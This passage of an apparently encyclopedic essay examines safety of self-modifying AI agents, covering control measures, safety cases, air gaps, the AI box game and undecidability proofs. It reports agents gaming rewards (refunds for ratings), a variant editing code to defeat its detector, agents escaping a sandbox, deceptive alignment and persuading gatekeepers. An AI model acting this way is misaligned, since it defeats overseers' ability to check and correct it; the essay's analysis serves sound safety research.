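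Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the safeguards, so it is unclear how much the safeguards contributed. They also report inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable answer, 91.5% in one place and 27.5% in another. The model only revised its answers in response to prompts, without changing its weights or saving anything for later tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting self-modification. The researchers acknowledge that the index would miss a fault the model had from the start, and that human oversight might fail with a very capable or deceptive system.

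### Model collapse

Model collapse is an older concern about models that learn from their own outputs. Researchers have used the term in several ways, but it usually means that outputs become narrower and less like human writing as a model trains repeatedly on text from earlier models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) reviews 2024 papers that found these effects, including a gradual loss of the ability to predict human text.

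Their experiments suggest that the damage depends on where the text comes from. Two Llama models got better at predicting human text after training on answers from several models, but not after training on answers from only one. They trained each model only once, so this doesn't establish that variety would prevent collapse over many generations. Collapse is also mainly a loss of quality and variety, so a model could avoid it and still become less safe.

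### Self-direction or the lack of a check

These experiments show that self-updating often makes agents less safe. They don't show that self-direction is the cause, because updates that people choose can have the same effect. Several studies have found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data makes models more willing to help with harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that although models refuse less often after such training, a simple classifier can still detect harmful requests from their internal activity.

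Since a harmful change does the same harm whoever chose it, self-direction can matter only by affecting which changes happen, how many there are and whether anyone checks them. To separate these, researchers could start with identical copies of an agent and treat them in four ways:

- The agent chooses its own updates, with no safety check.
- The agent chooses its own updates, and each must pass a safety check.
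- People choose the updates, with no safety check.
- People choose the updates, and each must pass the same safety check.

A fifth copy would receive no updates. The four updated copies would use the same tasks and receive the same number and kind of updates, and the researchers would compare them at similar levels of ability. The final safety tests would have to differ from those used in the check. Each condition would need many repetitions, since one refund was apparently enough to change the course of the customer-service experiment.

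| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Without a check, agents that choose their own updates lose more safety than agents that people update | Self-direction adds to the danger |
| Without a check, both lose about the same amount, and with a check both lose little | The missing check is the main cause |
| The check protects agents that people update better than agents that update themselves | An agent's own updates are harder to check |

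Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full, but some results cover parts of it. In the 40 cases used by Shao and colleagues, people wrote the memories and the models still behaved unsafely, so a harmful memory can affect an agent that did not choose it.

Schaffelder and Gatt kept the training questions the same but varied who wrote the answers. The model's safeguards weakened whether the answers came from people, from the model itself or from several models. Training on human answers also lowered the quality of the model's writing, but training on its own answers did not, so the harmful responses it then gave were more usable. When the researchers used prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, the small model trained on its own answers produced 36.3% of the responses that were both harmful and well written. An equal share among the four versions tested would have been 25%. The comparison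 isn't perfect, because the human answers were only about a third as long as the others.

Learning from its own answers can also help protect a model's existing behavior. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on a larger model's answers, on their own answers from before training, or by reinforcement learning on the answers they were currently giving. Reinforcement learning caused the least loss of other abilities. Having the model write new answers before each pass through the data also helped, probably because training on current answers changes less of what the model already does. These results include two safety tests, but the researchers averaged them with tests of other abilities. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) cautions that a model acting as its own teacher doesn't always get this benefit.

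Some evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that self-direction might affect safety. Absolute-Zero, which generates its own coding problems, became less safe, while Cho and colleagues found little average change in safety when people supplied the problems. But the two studies used different models, training settings and safety tests, so this evidence is weak.

A missing safety check explains the present results better than self-direction does. Harmful changes also occur when people choose the updates, and a supervisor can reduce them when the agent chooses. Self-direction may still increase the risk in practice, because an agent that updates itself after every task can make far more changes than people have time to review.

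## The argument that risk comes from placement, tasks and checks

If missing checks explain most of the lost safety in those experiments, the danger of a self-updating agent depends largely on how people run it. Some computer scientists and safety engineers hold a more general version of this view. They think a system can be called safe or unsafe only once someone specifies where it runs, what it is for and who is checking it. If they are right, the question of whether self-modifying AI is dangerous in itself has no answer without those details.

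### Why a safety question needs a context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious website. The email may just mention a deadline and ask the reader to follow a link, as an ordinary marketing email does. The harmful part is the website, which the model writing the email has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

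The reasoning has three steps:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on how someone uses it.
2. The model usually doesn't know how someone will use it, and a malicious user can hide this.
3. The model therefore cannot reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the main defences have to be outside the model.

Against phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which also work on emails that people write. Disinformation raises the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Even if a model never wrote anything false, a propagandist could use it to produce accurate summaries and then add the misleading context.

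Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Their claim is also mainly about misuse, and they think it applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking. This matters here because many of the failures in experiments on self-updating agents were accidents or reward hacking, with no malicious user.

Much of the argument still applies. The customer-service agent that came to associate refunds with high ratings would have cost its company little if a person had to approve each refund, and much more if it could pay customers directly. A tool that unpacks archives without checking them may be safe with a colleague's files but unsafe with a stranger's. Nobody could tell from either update alone how much harm it would do.

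A self-updating agent can keep using a saved lesson or tool after the setting in which someone approved it has changed. If safety depends on context, an approval should specify the uses it covers, and the operator should review the lesson or tool again when the agent gets a new job or new permissions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk that a new model adds to what existing technology already poses. For self-modification, this is the risk that a self-modifying agent adds beyond that of a fixed agent doing the same work. *SEABench* made this kind of comparison and found that self-updating agents failed somewhat more safety tests than fixed copies did.

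The essay favours looking for misuse after the fact, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more about a user's purpose than any single request. Similarly, an agent's last hundred updates might show a steady drift towards leniency that a reviewer would miss reading them one at a time.

### Limiting what a capable system can reach

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument about misuse to the fear of losing control of AI. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. The fear is that growing capability will give a system more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, and want to limit how much power it brings. Those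 who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that its power can be limited, and concentrate on alignment, which tries to ensure that a powerful system does not act against human interests.

Recursive self-improvement makes a system more capable but doesn't automatically give it more power. A system that makes itself ten times better at programming gains little power if it can still only submit code for people to accept or reject.

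Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action. They argue that this removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer methods from computer security and safety engineering, several of which would suit a self-updating agent:

| Control | What it does | How it could apply to a self-updating agent |
|---|---|---|
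| Least privilege | Gives a program only the access that its task requires | The agent can edit its notes but not its permissions |
| Circuit breaker | Stops a process when a measurement passes a limit | Updates stop if the agent does much worse on a fixed safety test |
| Reversible actions | Let people undo a change | The operator keeps every earlier version |
| Audit | Examines a system before use or at intervals | Testers compare the current version with the original |
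| Escalation | Sends uncertain or risky decisions to a person | Notes take effect at once, but new tools wait for approval |

The essay also argues that ordinary caution will remove badly behaved systems before they can do much damage. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with an important decision.

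This protection is weaker for a system that keeps changing after its trial. If the customer-service agent's trial had ended at round 50, its operators would have missed the later decline. They would need to repeat the trial as updates accumulated, and perhaps return the agent to less important work after a large change.

### Safety engineering before and after deployment

Safety engineers reached a similar view through their work on aircraft, medical devices and other machines. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* describes safety as a property of a whole system that inherently depends on context. In many industries, developers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. McDermid and colleagues call this approach "downstream" safety. They contrast it with "upstream" safety, in which AI developers test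 what a general model can do, with less attention to how people will use it.

Neither downstream nor upstream safety approaches fully suit a system that updates itself. Downstream safety has traditionally treated deployment as the critical decision and scrutinized later updates less, but an agent that updates itself after every task makes most of its changes after deployment. Upstream frameworks allow for faster change but include little about where the changes will matter. McDermid and colleagues conclude that a safety case for a rapidly changing model has to change with it.

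They discuss four arguments that such a safety case might use. A self-modifying system could undermine any of them:

| Argument | What the developer claims | How a self-update could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system cannot cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting | The agent writes a tool that gives it the missing ability |
| Control | Existing measures will prevent the harm | The agent changes something that a measure relies on |
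| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | The agent learns a bad habit from its work |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The update exploits a weakness that the adviser shares |

The argument from placement relies mainly on control. Control has an advantage over trustworthiness because it can work even when nobody understands why the agent behaves as it does. But the operator has to know which measures the agent's changes could affect. The Darwin Gödel Machine variant defeated a detector because it could edit code the detector relied on.

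McDermid and colleagues are especially doubtful about deference because it is prone to common mode failure. This happens when several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. Engineers often add a second component in case the first fails, but this helps much less if both run the same faulty software. Two AI models trained on the same data may likewise share limitations, which is a concern when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote.

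A system can also do harm when every part works as designed. Car engineers call the study of this problem the "safety of the intended function". For example, the workflow that AFlow produced worked as intended but made the agent less safe. A check for malfunctions alone would not have caught this.

The setting includes people and institutions as well as machines. According to an essay on risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reducing the hazard in each component may not reduce the harm. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities later built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had contributed to the deaths along with the failed levee.

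The failure in the refund experiment also had several causes. A company could have prevented it by stopping the agent from updating its memory, by choosing a measure of success other than customer ratings, or by requiring approval for large refunds. So the agent's ability to modify itself contributed to the harm, but restricting that ability was only one way to prevent it.

### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

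AI could perhaps improve very quickly even if no agent modified itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that the most direct route to an intelligence explosion is to automate AI research and development. Different AI services could do the many separate tasks involved. One could propose designs, another prepare training data and a third run tests, and together they could produce better versions of all three. The technology would improve recursively, but no single service would need to control the process or rewrite itself.

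Drexler calls the eventual result "comprehensive AI services", a collection of services that could do almost any task, including developing new services. It could still build agents when people wanted them, but those agents would not drive the development process. He expects strongly self-modifying agents to become less useful in such a world, even though they would be easier to build.

Learning from experience does not have to happen inside each agent either. Drexler illustrates the benefits of pooling experience with self-driving vehicles. A company can collect data from a whole fleet, train one new version centrally and send it to every car. If a company's customer-service agents learned this way, reviewers could test one common update instead of one for each agent. But a harmful update that passed the tests would reach every agent at once.

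Drexler argues that this arrangement also makes oversight easier, because people can guide and monitor research without taking part in every step of the central development loop. In his view, basic research can therefore move fast without sacrificing safety. He treats systems that act in the world separately, because they raise different concerns.

Anthropic's use of Claude partly fits this description, since no running copy has to alter itself. But copies of Claude are less independent than services built on different models would be, so they are more likely to fail in the same way. Other developers have built agents that modify themselves, such as Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works. This shows that developers see some value in self-modifying agents now, but it doesn't refute Drexler, whose prediction is about a world that already has very capable general services.

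Drexler's model divides the work among separate services, which gives people more places to put checks, but they still have to make those checks work. He acknowledges that the services could help people build dangerous agents or strengthen malicious users. He also says that researchers need to study how to prevent a collection of services from behaving like a single agent.

### How much the check matters

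A made-up example shows how much the argument depends on checks. Suppose that 1% of an agent's updates are harmful, and that whether one update is harmful has no bearing on the next. Let h be the share of updates that are harmful, c the share of harmful updates that a check catches, and n the number of updates. The chance that at least one harmful update takes effect is

    1 − (1 − h × (1 − c))ⁿ

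| Situation | Harmful updates that the check catches | Number of updates | Chance that at least one harmful update takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 100 | 63% |
| Good check | 95% | 100 | 5% |
| Weakened check | 50% | 100 | 39% |
| Good check, more updates | 95% | 1,000 | 39% |

The first two rows give the strongest support for the argument from placement. The same agent proposes harmful updates equally often in both, but the check makes a harmful update about 13 times less likely to take effect.

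In the third row, the agent's own changes have weakened the check. It might have deleted a test, altered a log or learned to write changes that the reviewer tends to approve. The chance of a harmful update is about eight times as high as with the good check. This row assumes the check is weak throughout. If the check declined steadily from 95% to 50% over the 100 updates, the chance would be about 24%, then 39% for the next 100.

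The argument therefore depends on the check staying independent of the system, and it weakens when the system's changes degrade the check. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies safety engineering to AI, describes loss of control as an unfolding process, or even a vicious cycle, more than a single decisive moment. Here, one harmful update could start such a process by weakening the check, making it easier for the next harmful update to pass.

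The last row shows that the number of updates matters even if the check never gets worse. An agent that updates itself after every task could reach 1,000 updates much sooner than human engineers would. To keep the same level of safety over the same period, its operator would need a better check than the engineers had.

Adding a second check that also catches 95% of harmful updates could greatly reduce the risk. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, one harmful update in 400 passes both, and the chance of one getting through over 100 updates falls to about 0.25%. If both miss the same updates, the second check adds nothing and the chance stays at 5%. Such shared mistakes, known as common mode failure, are therefore a major concern when one AI model reviews another.

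A 95% catch rate may be optimistic, because the safeguards in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* only halved the share of harmful updates. The example also counts harmful updates without measuring how much harm each one does. One bad update to an agent that pays invoices could do more harm than ten to an agent that works on practice problems.

### Whether safety can belong to the system

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have replied that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that some problems can sensibly be fixed in the model. Other problems are better fixed by changing the software around the model or the way people use it. The critics argue that choosing where to make a fix takes careful judgement, and that a general rule against either kind is unhelpful.

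The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is useful to align models and to test them by trying to make them misbehave. The sides still disagree about how much this work can achieve, and so about where most of the effort should go.

Developers of self-modifying systems also have good reason to work on the model itself. A model that tends to tamper with tests or save unsafe lessons may do so wherever people use it, and some operators will have poor checks or none. Reducing that tendency before release helps all of them. But the agent's later updates could undo the improvement, as happened when models lost some of their safety while training themselves, so later changes still need to be checked.

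A more serious objection is that a capable system can change the setting it was placed in. The argument from placement assumes that an operator can choose a safe setting for a risky system and that the setting will stay safe. But the system might edit its permissions, write a tool that connects to a new service or persuade someone to give it more access. A safety assessment of the original setting would then no longer apply.

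This can happen without the agent planning it. People tend to give more access to agents that do useful work. For example, an Anthropic engineer let Claude investigate crashes on a live computing cluster. If an agent becomes more useful by improving itself, its operators may give it more access while its behaviour becomes less familiar to them.

Critics who take the objection furthest think that a sufficiently capable system could overcome any control, so safety would have to come from its goals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough. Verma (2026) makes a more practical criticism in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, arguing that people cannot contain what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with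 AI's capabilities. An unnoticed failure of a check is also worse than a visible one, because the operator keeps relying on the check.

### How defenders answer

*AI as Normal Technology* anticipates part of this objection in its discussion of deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims until it has enough power to act against them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an important but not impossible engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. Financial controls, safety regulations and other institutions also limit what a deceptive system could do. These answers are persuasive if the system's abilities are close to those of people using AI tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but less so if it can find weaknesses faster than people can repair them.

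In 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known methods of control would have prevented the most prominent case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On their account, the agents could change their context because OpenAI had not protected it well enough. This supports the argument from placement, but it also shows that a known control offers no protection if a company doesn't use it.

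Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in research on new methods, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and organisational changes that ensure people use them. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think extra spending on control would achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing rather than widespread use. These admissions are particularly relevant to self-modification because much of it happens during development, and because skill in cybersecurity is one of the abilities most likely to help an agent change the setting it runs in.

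Another answer is to put some defences where no single agent can reach them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that restricting access to powerful models is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Openly available models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly. The essay favours resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which includes fixing weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic biological material. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence and treats alignment as only one of many.

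An agent that disabled its own monitor would still have to get past these defences. But they would not help the operator regain control of the agent, and they take time to build. The essay on government intervention acknowledges that many schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended.

Narayanan also accepts that recursive self-improvement could go beyond what his argument covers. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference, he defends the idea of AI as normal technology "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 post, he argues that more capable AI need not reduce safety while people can still oversee the process at enough points, even if they don't take part in every task. He calls the resulting human bottleneck "a good thing". But he thinks this could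 stop being true in a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors without people, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. He quotes a statement by OpenAI, which also says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely.

This position is consistent with the argument from placement, because the danger in a closed loop comes partly from removing the people who could check it. Anyone who holds it must also accept that one form of self-modification deserves special rules wherever it runs. A company could keep human reviewers and still lose most of the protection they provide if they could no longer understand the work they were approving. The critics' objection would then apply even though nobody had formally removed a check.

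## Containment, air gaps and the arguments that they fail

Containment can still work when reviewers no longer understand the changes they approve, because it limits the channels through which a system can affect the outside world, such as network connections, payment accounts, machinery and text on a screen. Supporters think this could make even a badly behaved system fairly safe. Critics reply that a sufficiently capable system would get past any limits, or that limits strict enough to be safe would make the system useless.

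### The case for fewer channels

The argument for containment has three steps:

1. A system can harm people only by affecting something outside its own computer.
2. It can do that only through some channel.
3. Removing a channel therefore prevents every harm that depends on it, whatever the system's goals are.

Removing a connection is especially useful for self-modifying systems, because the connection stays absent even though changes to the agent can make a safety test out of date and its good habits can fade.

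In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides methods of controlling a very capable AI into two groups. Motivation selection tries to give the system good goals, while capability control limits what it can do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, list his four kinds of capability control. Self-modification could weaken each of them in a different way:

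| Method | What it involves | How self-modification could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Physical isolation, or limits on the information that goes in and out | The system gets better at finding gaps |
| Incentives | Rewards that people control | The system stops valuing the rewards |
| Stunting | Slower hardware or poorer data | The system learns to do more with what it has |
| Tripwires | Triggers that shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous | The system changes in a way that the triggers don't measure |

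Incentives depend on the system's goals, so they give the least protection if those goals change. According to a participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom thinks it is difficult to stunt an AI enough that it can't improve itself beyond its operators' control, yet still keep it useful. A summary of Bostrom's book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, adds that people would have to put any of these methods in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to limit.

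In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal form of boxing that he called "leakproof". Developers would build an AI inside a simulated world, where it could act freely without directly affecting the real one. They would watch how it behaved in many situations before deciding whether to give it more access. Chalmers also suggested running the AI's own processes separately from the simulation. If the AI examined its simulated surroundings, it would then find no trace of the program that produced its thoughts, so it would have a harder time modifying itself. If it seemed safe, the developers could allow limited communication and later give it access to its own code.

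Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him. Developers learn nothing from a simulation unless they observe it, and observing it lets information out. They would also have to keep out information about people, because the system could use it to predict and influence them. Today's language models fail this condition because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. Chalmers still thought an imperfect version worthwhile for early systems, and almost certainly safer than giving an AI a physical body.

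Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined a simpler arrangement in 2012. Their "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions. It needs no network connection or machinery, so its operators can concentrate on a single channel, its answers. They can also make that channel narrower. A system that answers n yes-or-no questions can send only

    2ⁿ

different messages. Twenty questions allow about a million. By comparison, 1,000 characters of text, using only the 26 letters and a space, allow 27¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A single wrong "yes" can still be disastrous if the question is whether a reactor is safe to restart, but yes-or-no answers leave very little room for persuasion or hidden instructions.

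### What an air gap adds to a sandbox

A sandbox is software, often running on a computer with a network connection. It relies on settings and programs to block most uses of that connection, and a fault in any of these can leave the connection usable. An air gap physically separates the computer from outside networks, so a software fault is much less likely to open a way out. This is particularly useful with an agent that edits code, because it may be able to defeat software checks that way but cannot connect a network cable. One Darwin Gödel Machine variant defeated a detector by editing code.

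In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, several security specialists called for stronger isolation. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure". She points out that the environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit systems in nuclear power plants, where operators often use air gaps, and says the nuclear industry's idea of "safe" differs greatly from that of large technology companies.

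Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, thinks air gaps are now necessary because agents will look for weaknesses in whatever contains them. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports his view and a similar one from Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl. A true air gap would put the models on dedicated computers with no physical connection to the internet or to a company's other systems. Sidhu and Scott both work for firms that sell security services, but Khlaaf's criticism of the sandbox supports their argument.

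The comparison with nuclear plants works best for testing. A plant's safety computer does its whole job inside the plant. A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities can copy the test problems and software onto the isolated machines beforehand, and needs only a score and some logs back. The comparison works less well for ordinary use, because an AI system is valuable mostly for what it sends out.

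Even research can be difficult behind an air gap. The first Darwin Gödel Machine agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic does not release, so the researchers could not have copied the model onto an isolated computer of their own. In general, each channel that an operator removes also removes some of the uses:

| Arrangement | Channels that remain | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
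| Sandbox with approved services | Those services, the system's output and any faults in the sandbox | Some convenience |
| Air gap with full written output | Text and files that people carry out | Live data, outside services and quick updates |
| Air gap with yes-or-no answers | One of two answers to each question | Explanations, designs and computer code |
| Complete isolation | None that anyone intends | All use of the system |

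Alfonseca and colleagues call the balance between security and usability a crucial concern. The most secure arrangement defeats the purpose of building the system.

### Useful output is also a channel

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that containment fails even if the box is perfect. An AI whose computers lay under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe, but nobody could use it to cure cancer. In a second example, the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who hopes to get technology from it that no human could invent. To build that technology, Alice will almost certainly have to do things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act on the outside world through her.

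This can happen without the AI manipulating Alice. She may be sceptical and careful throughout and still build a machine whose effects she cannot predict. In this argument, her task is like checking a device made by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick her.

The argument is especially relevant when the output is a successor. Suppose a company keeps an AI behind an air gap and has it design the next model. If the company then runs that model on ordinary computers, any fault in the design leaves the isolated environment with it, even though nobody has broken the containment. An air gap can protect the outside world during the design work, but the successor's safety afterwards depends on how well people can examine it.

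One reply is that operators could limit a contained system to questions whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them in a minute. Proofs are similar, which is why Amin's small proof checker is useful. This restriction would rule out many of the most valuable uses, though, such as designing new drugs, which people would have to test in trials. Trials can miss slow or rare effects, and a designer with bad intentions could choose such effects deliberately.

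Another reply is to remove the system's reason to influence the reader. A later oracle design, the counterfactual oracle, works roughly as follows:

1. The system writes an answer, such as a prediction of next week's wheat price.
2. A random event occasionally hides the answer, so that nobody reads it.
3. If nobody reads the answer, a program later compares it with what actually happened and gives the system a score.
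4. If somebody does read it, the score is a fixed number that the answer cannot change.

The system is scored only on the accuracy of answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. The design needs questions whose true answers become known later. It also assumes that the system keeps pursuing the score its designers chose, but self-modification could change that goal.

The supplement goes too far in concluding that people lose the safety as soon as they use the system. Its argument shows that any useful system carries some risk, but an AI that can answer only yes or no is still much safer than an identical one with access to a bank account. An operator can choose how much risk to accept in exchange for more use.

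The supplement also argues that developers won't use strict containment even if it works. AI companies train their models on computers connected to the internet, let them run code, and earn more from a model that can read a customer's email. A company that contained its models strictly might lose to one that didn't. This is a serious practical problem, but it comes from companies' choices and applies to any costly safety measure. It is a better argument for requiring containment in dangerous work than for abandoning it.

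### Persuading the gatekeeper

A contained system might also persuade someone to let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky turned a disagreement about this into a game. One player plays an AI in a sealed computer, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide beforehand never to give in, and can refuse every request. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and the release counts only if the gatekeeper does it knowingly and voluntarily.

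Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they did not let him out. Both let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

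*AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, reports that Justin Corwin ran 26 AI box games without a time limit and also won many of them, but not all. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a version in which the gatekeeper only had to avoid typing one phrase for two hours.

Yudkowsky's rules forbid either player to reveal anything but the result, because he wanted to keep readers from picking out the winning argument and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have heard an argument that would persuade a real operator, or responded to something that mattered only within the game. The stakes are also uncertain, because the online supplement describes a $20 bet that the gatekeeper paid after losing, whereas under the 2002 rules only the AI player pays. The supplement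 may describe a different game.

Yudkowsky also played only five games, of which he won three. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning would run from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because he chose opponents who doubted that an AI could persuade them or who offered to pay for a game. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". But if the reports are accurate, they show that at least some people who had firmly decided to keep the AI in the box could be talked out of it.

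The game differs from real containment in ways that favour each side:

| | In the game | With a real contained system |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader | A person pretending to be an AI | An AI that might be more persuasive than any person |
| Stakes | Usually a small sum of money | Perhaps many lives, but also large promised benefits |
| Decision | One gatekeeper decides alone | Operators can require several people to agree |
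| Time | The gatekeeper has to keep talking | People can stop, wait a day and ask for advice |
| Evidence | The AI player invents the results of any test | People can run their own tests |

Operators can therefore do a lot to reduce the risk of persuasion. Requiring several gatekeepers to agree helps, unless the same argument would persuade them all, another common-mode failure. It is better to let the system talk only to people who cannot release it.

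These measures protect the decision to release the AI, but a persuasive system may not need to be released. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a gatekeeper who behaved like a slow bureaucracy, calling some proposals illegal and consulting imaginary colleagues about others. The AI player never got out, but within the game's fiction the gatekeeper gave the AI access to hospital databases and live video from people's phones. A real operator might likewise refuse to open the box but approve, one at a time, enough requests to make the box irrelevant.

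An agent that updates itself could also become persuasive without aiming to. If it keeps the wording of requests its reviewers approved and drops the wording of those they rejected, it may gradually learn what convinces them.

### The proof that harm is undecidable

Operators might prefer to have a program check each action a system is about to take and block the harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can do this correctly in every case. They start from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

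Let R be the program of a very capable machine, and D its input, which describes the state of the world. The operators want a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly answers whether running R on D would harm people. Now take any program T and any input I, and consider this program:

    HaltHarm(T, I):
        run T on I
        then run HarmHumans()

HarmHumans stands for any action that harms people and takes a finite time. The proof has four steps:

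1. Assume that Harm exists.
2. T runs in isolation, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T eventually stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
3. Apply Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). The answer is "yes" if T stops and "no" if it doesn't.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So Harm does not exist.

To apply this to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general. In the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan says that the difficulty makes a containment algorithm "unusable".

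The mathematics is sound, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. By the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if some strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. A program that blocks everything would prevent all harm but fail the second requirement. So the proof rules out a checker that makes no mistakes of either kind, but not one that sometimes blocks a harmless action. The same is true of the gates for self-improvement that Moser and colleagues studied.

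Like Rice's theorem, the proof leaves open whether people can check a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can see is harmless. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Even *On Controllability of AI*, which considers powerful AI uncontainable, acknowledges that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

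Alfonseca and colleagues give another example of the difference. Among very simple programs of a given size, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No method can identify the busy beaver for every size, but people can sometimes identify it for a particular size. When their paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best candidate with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver. In 2024, a group of volunteers proved that it was by examining the possible programs of that size.

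CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligent machine would run arbitrary programs. Its developers could design it not to, and the programs it had reason to run would mostly be likely to finish and help with its work. This reply is good for a system with fixed code but weaker for one that modifies itself. A self-modifying coding agent keeps writing and running new programs, so its operators have to check each one. If the agent has learned from earlier rejections, its new programs may also be the hardest to judge.

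**A cautious gatekeeper.** *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines what a gatekeeper can and cannot do if it reads each program that an AI assistant proposes to run. The gatekeeper may require evidence that a machine can verify in a finite time. One program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote, is true. Running it for a million steps without incident does not prove that the next step is safe.

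For some rules, a gatekeeper can at least recognise every violation by watching long enough. For others, it can't do even that:

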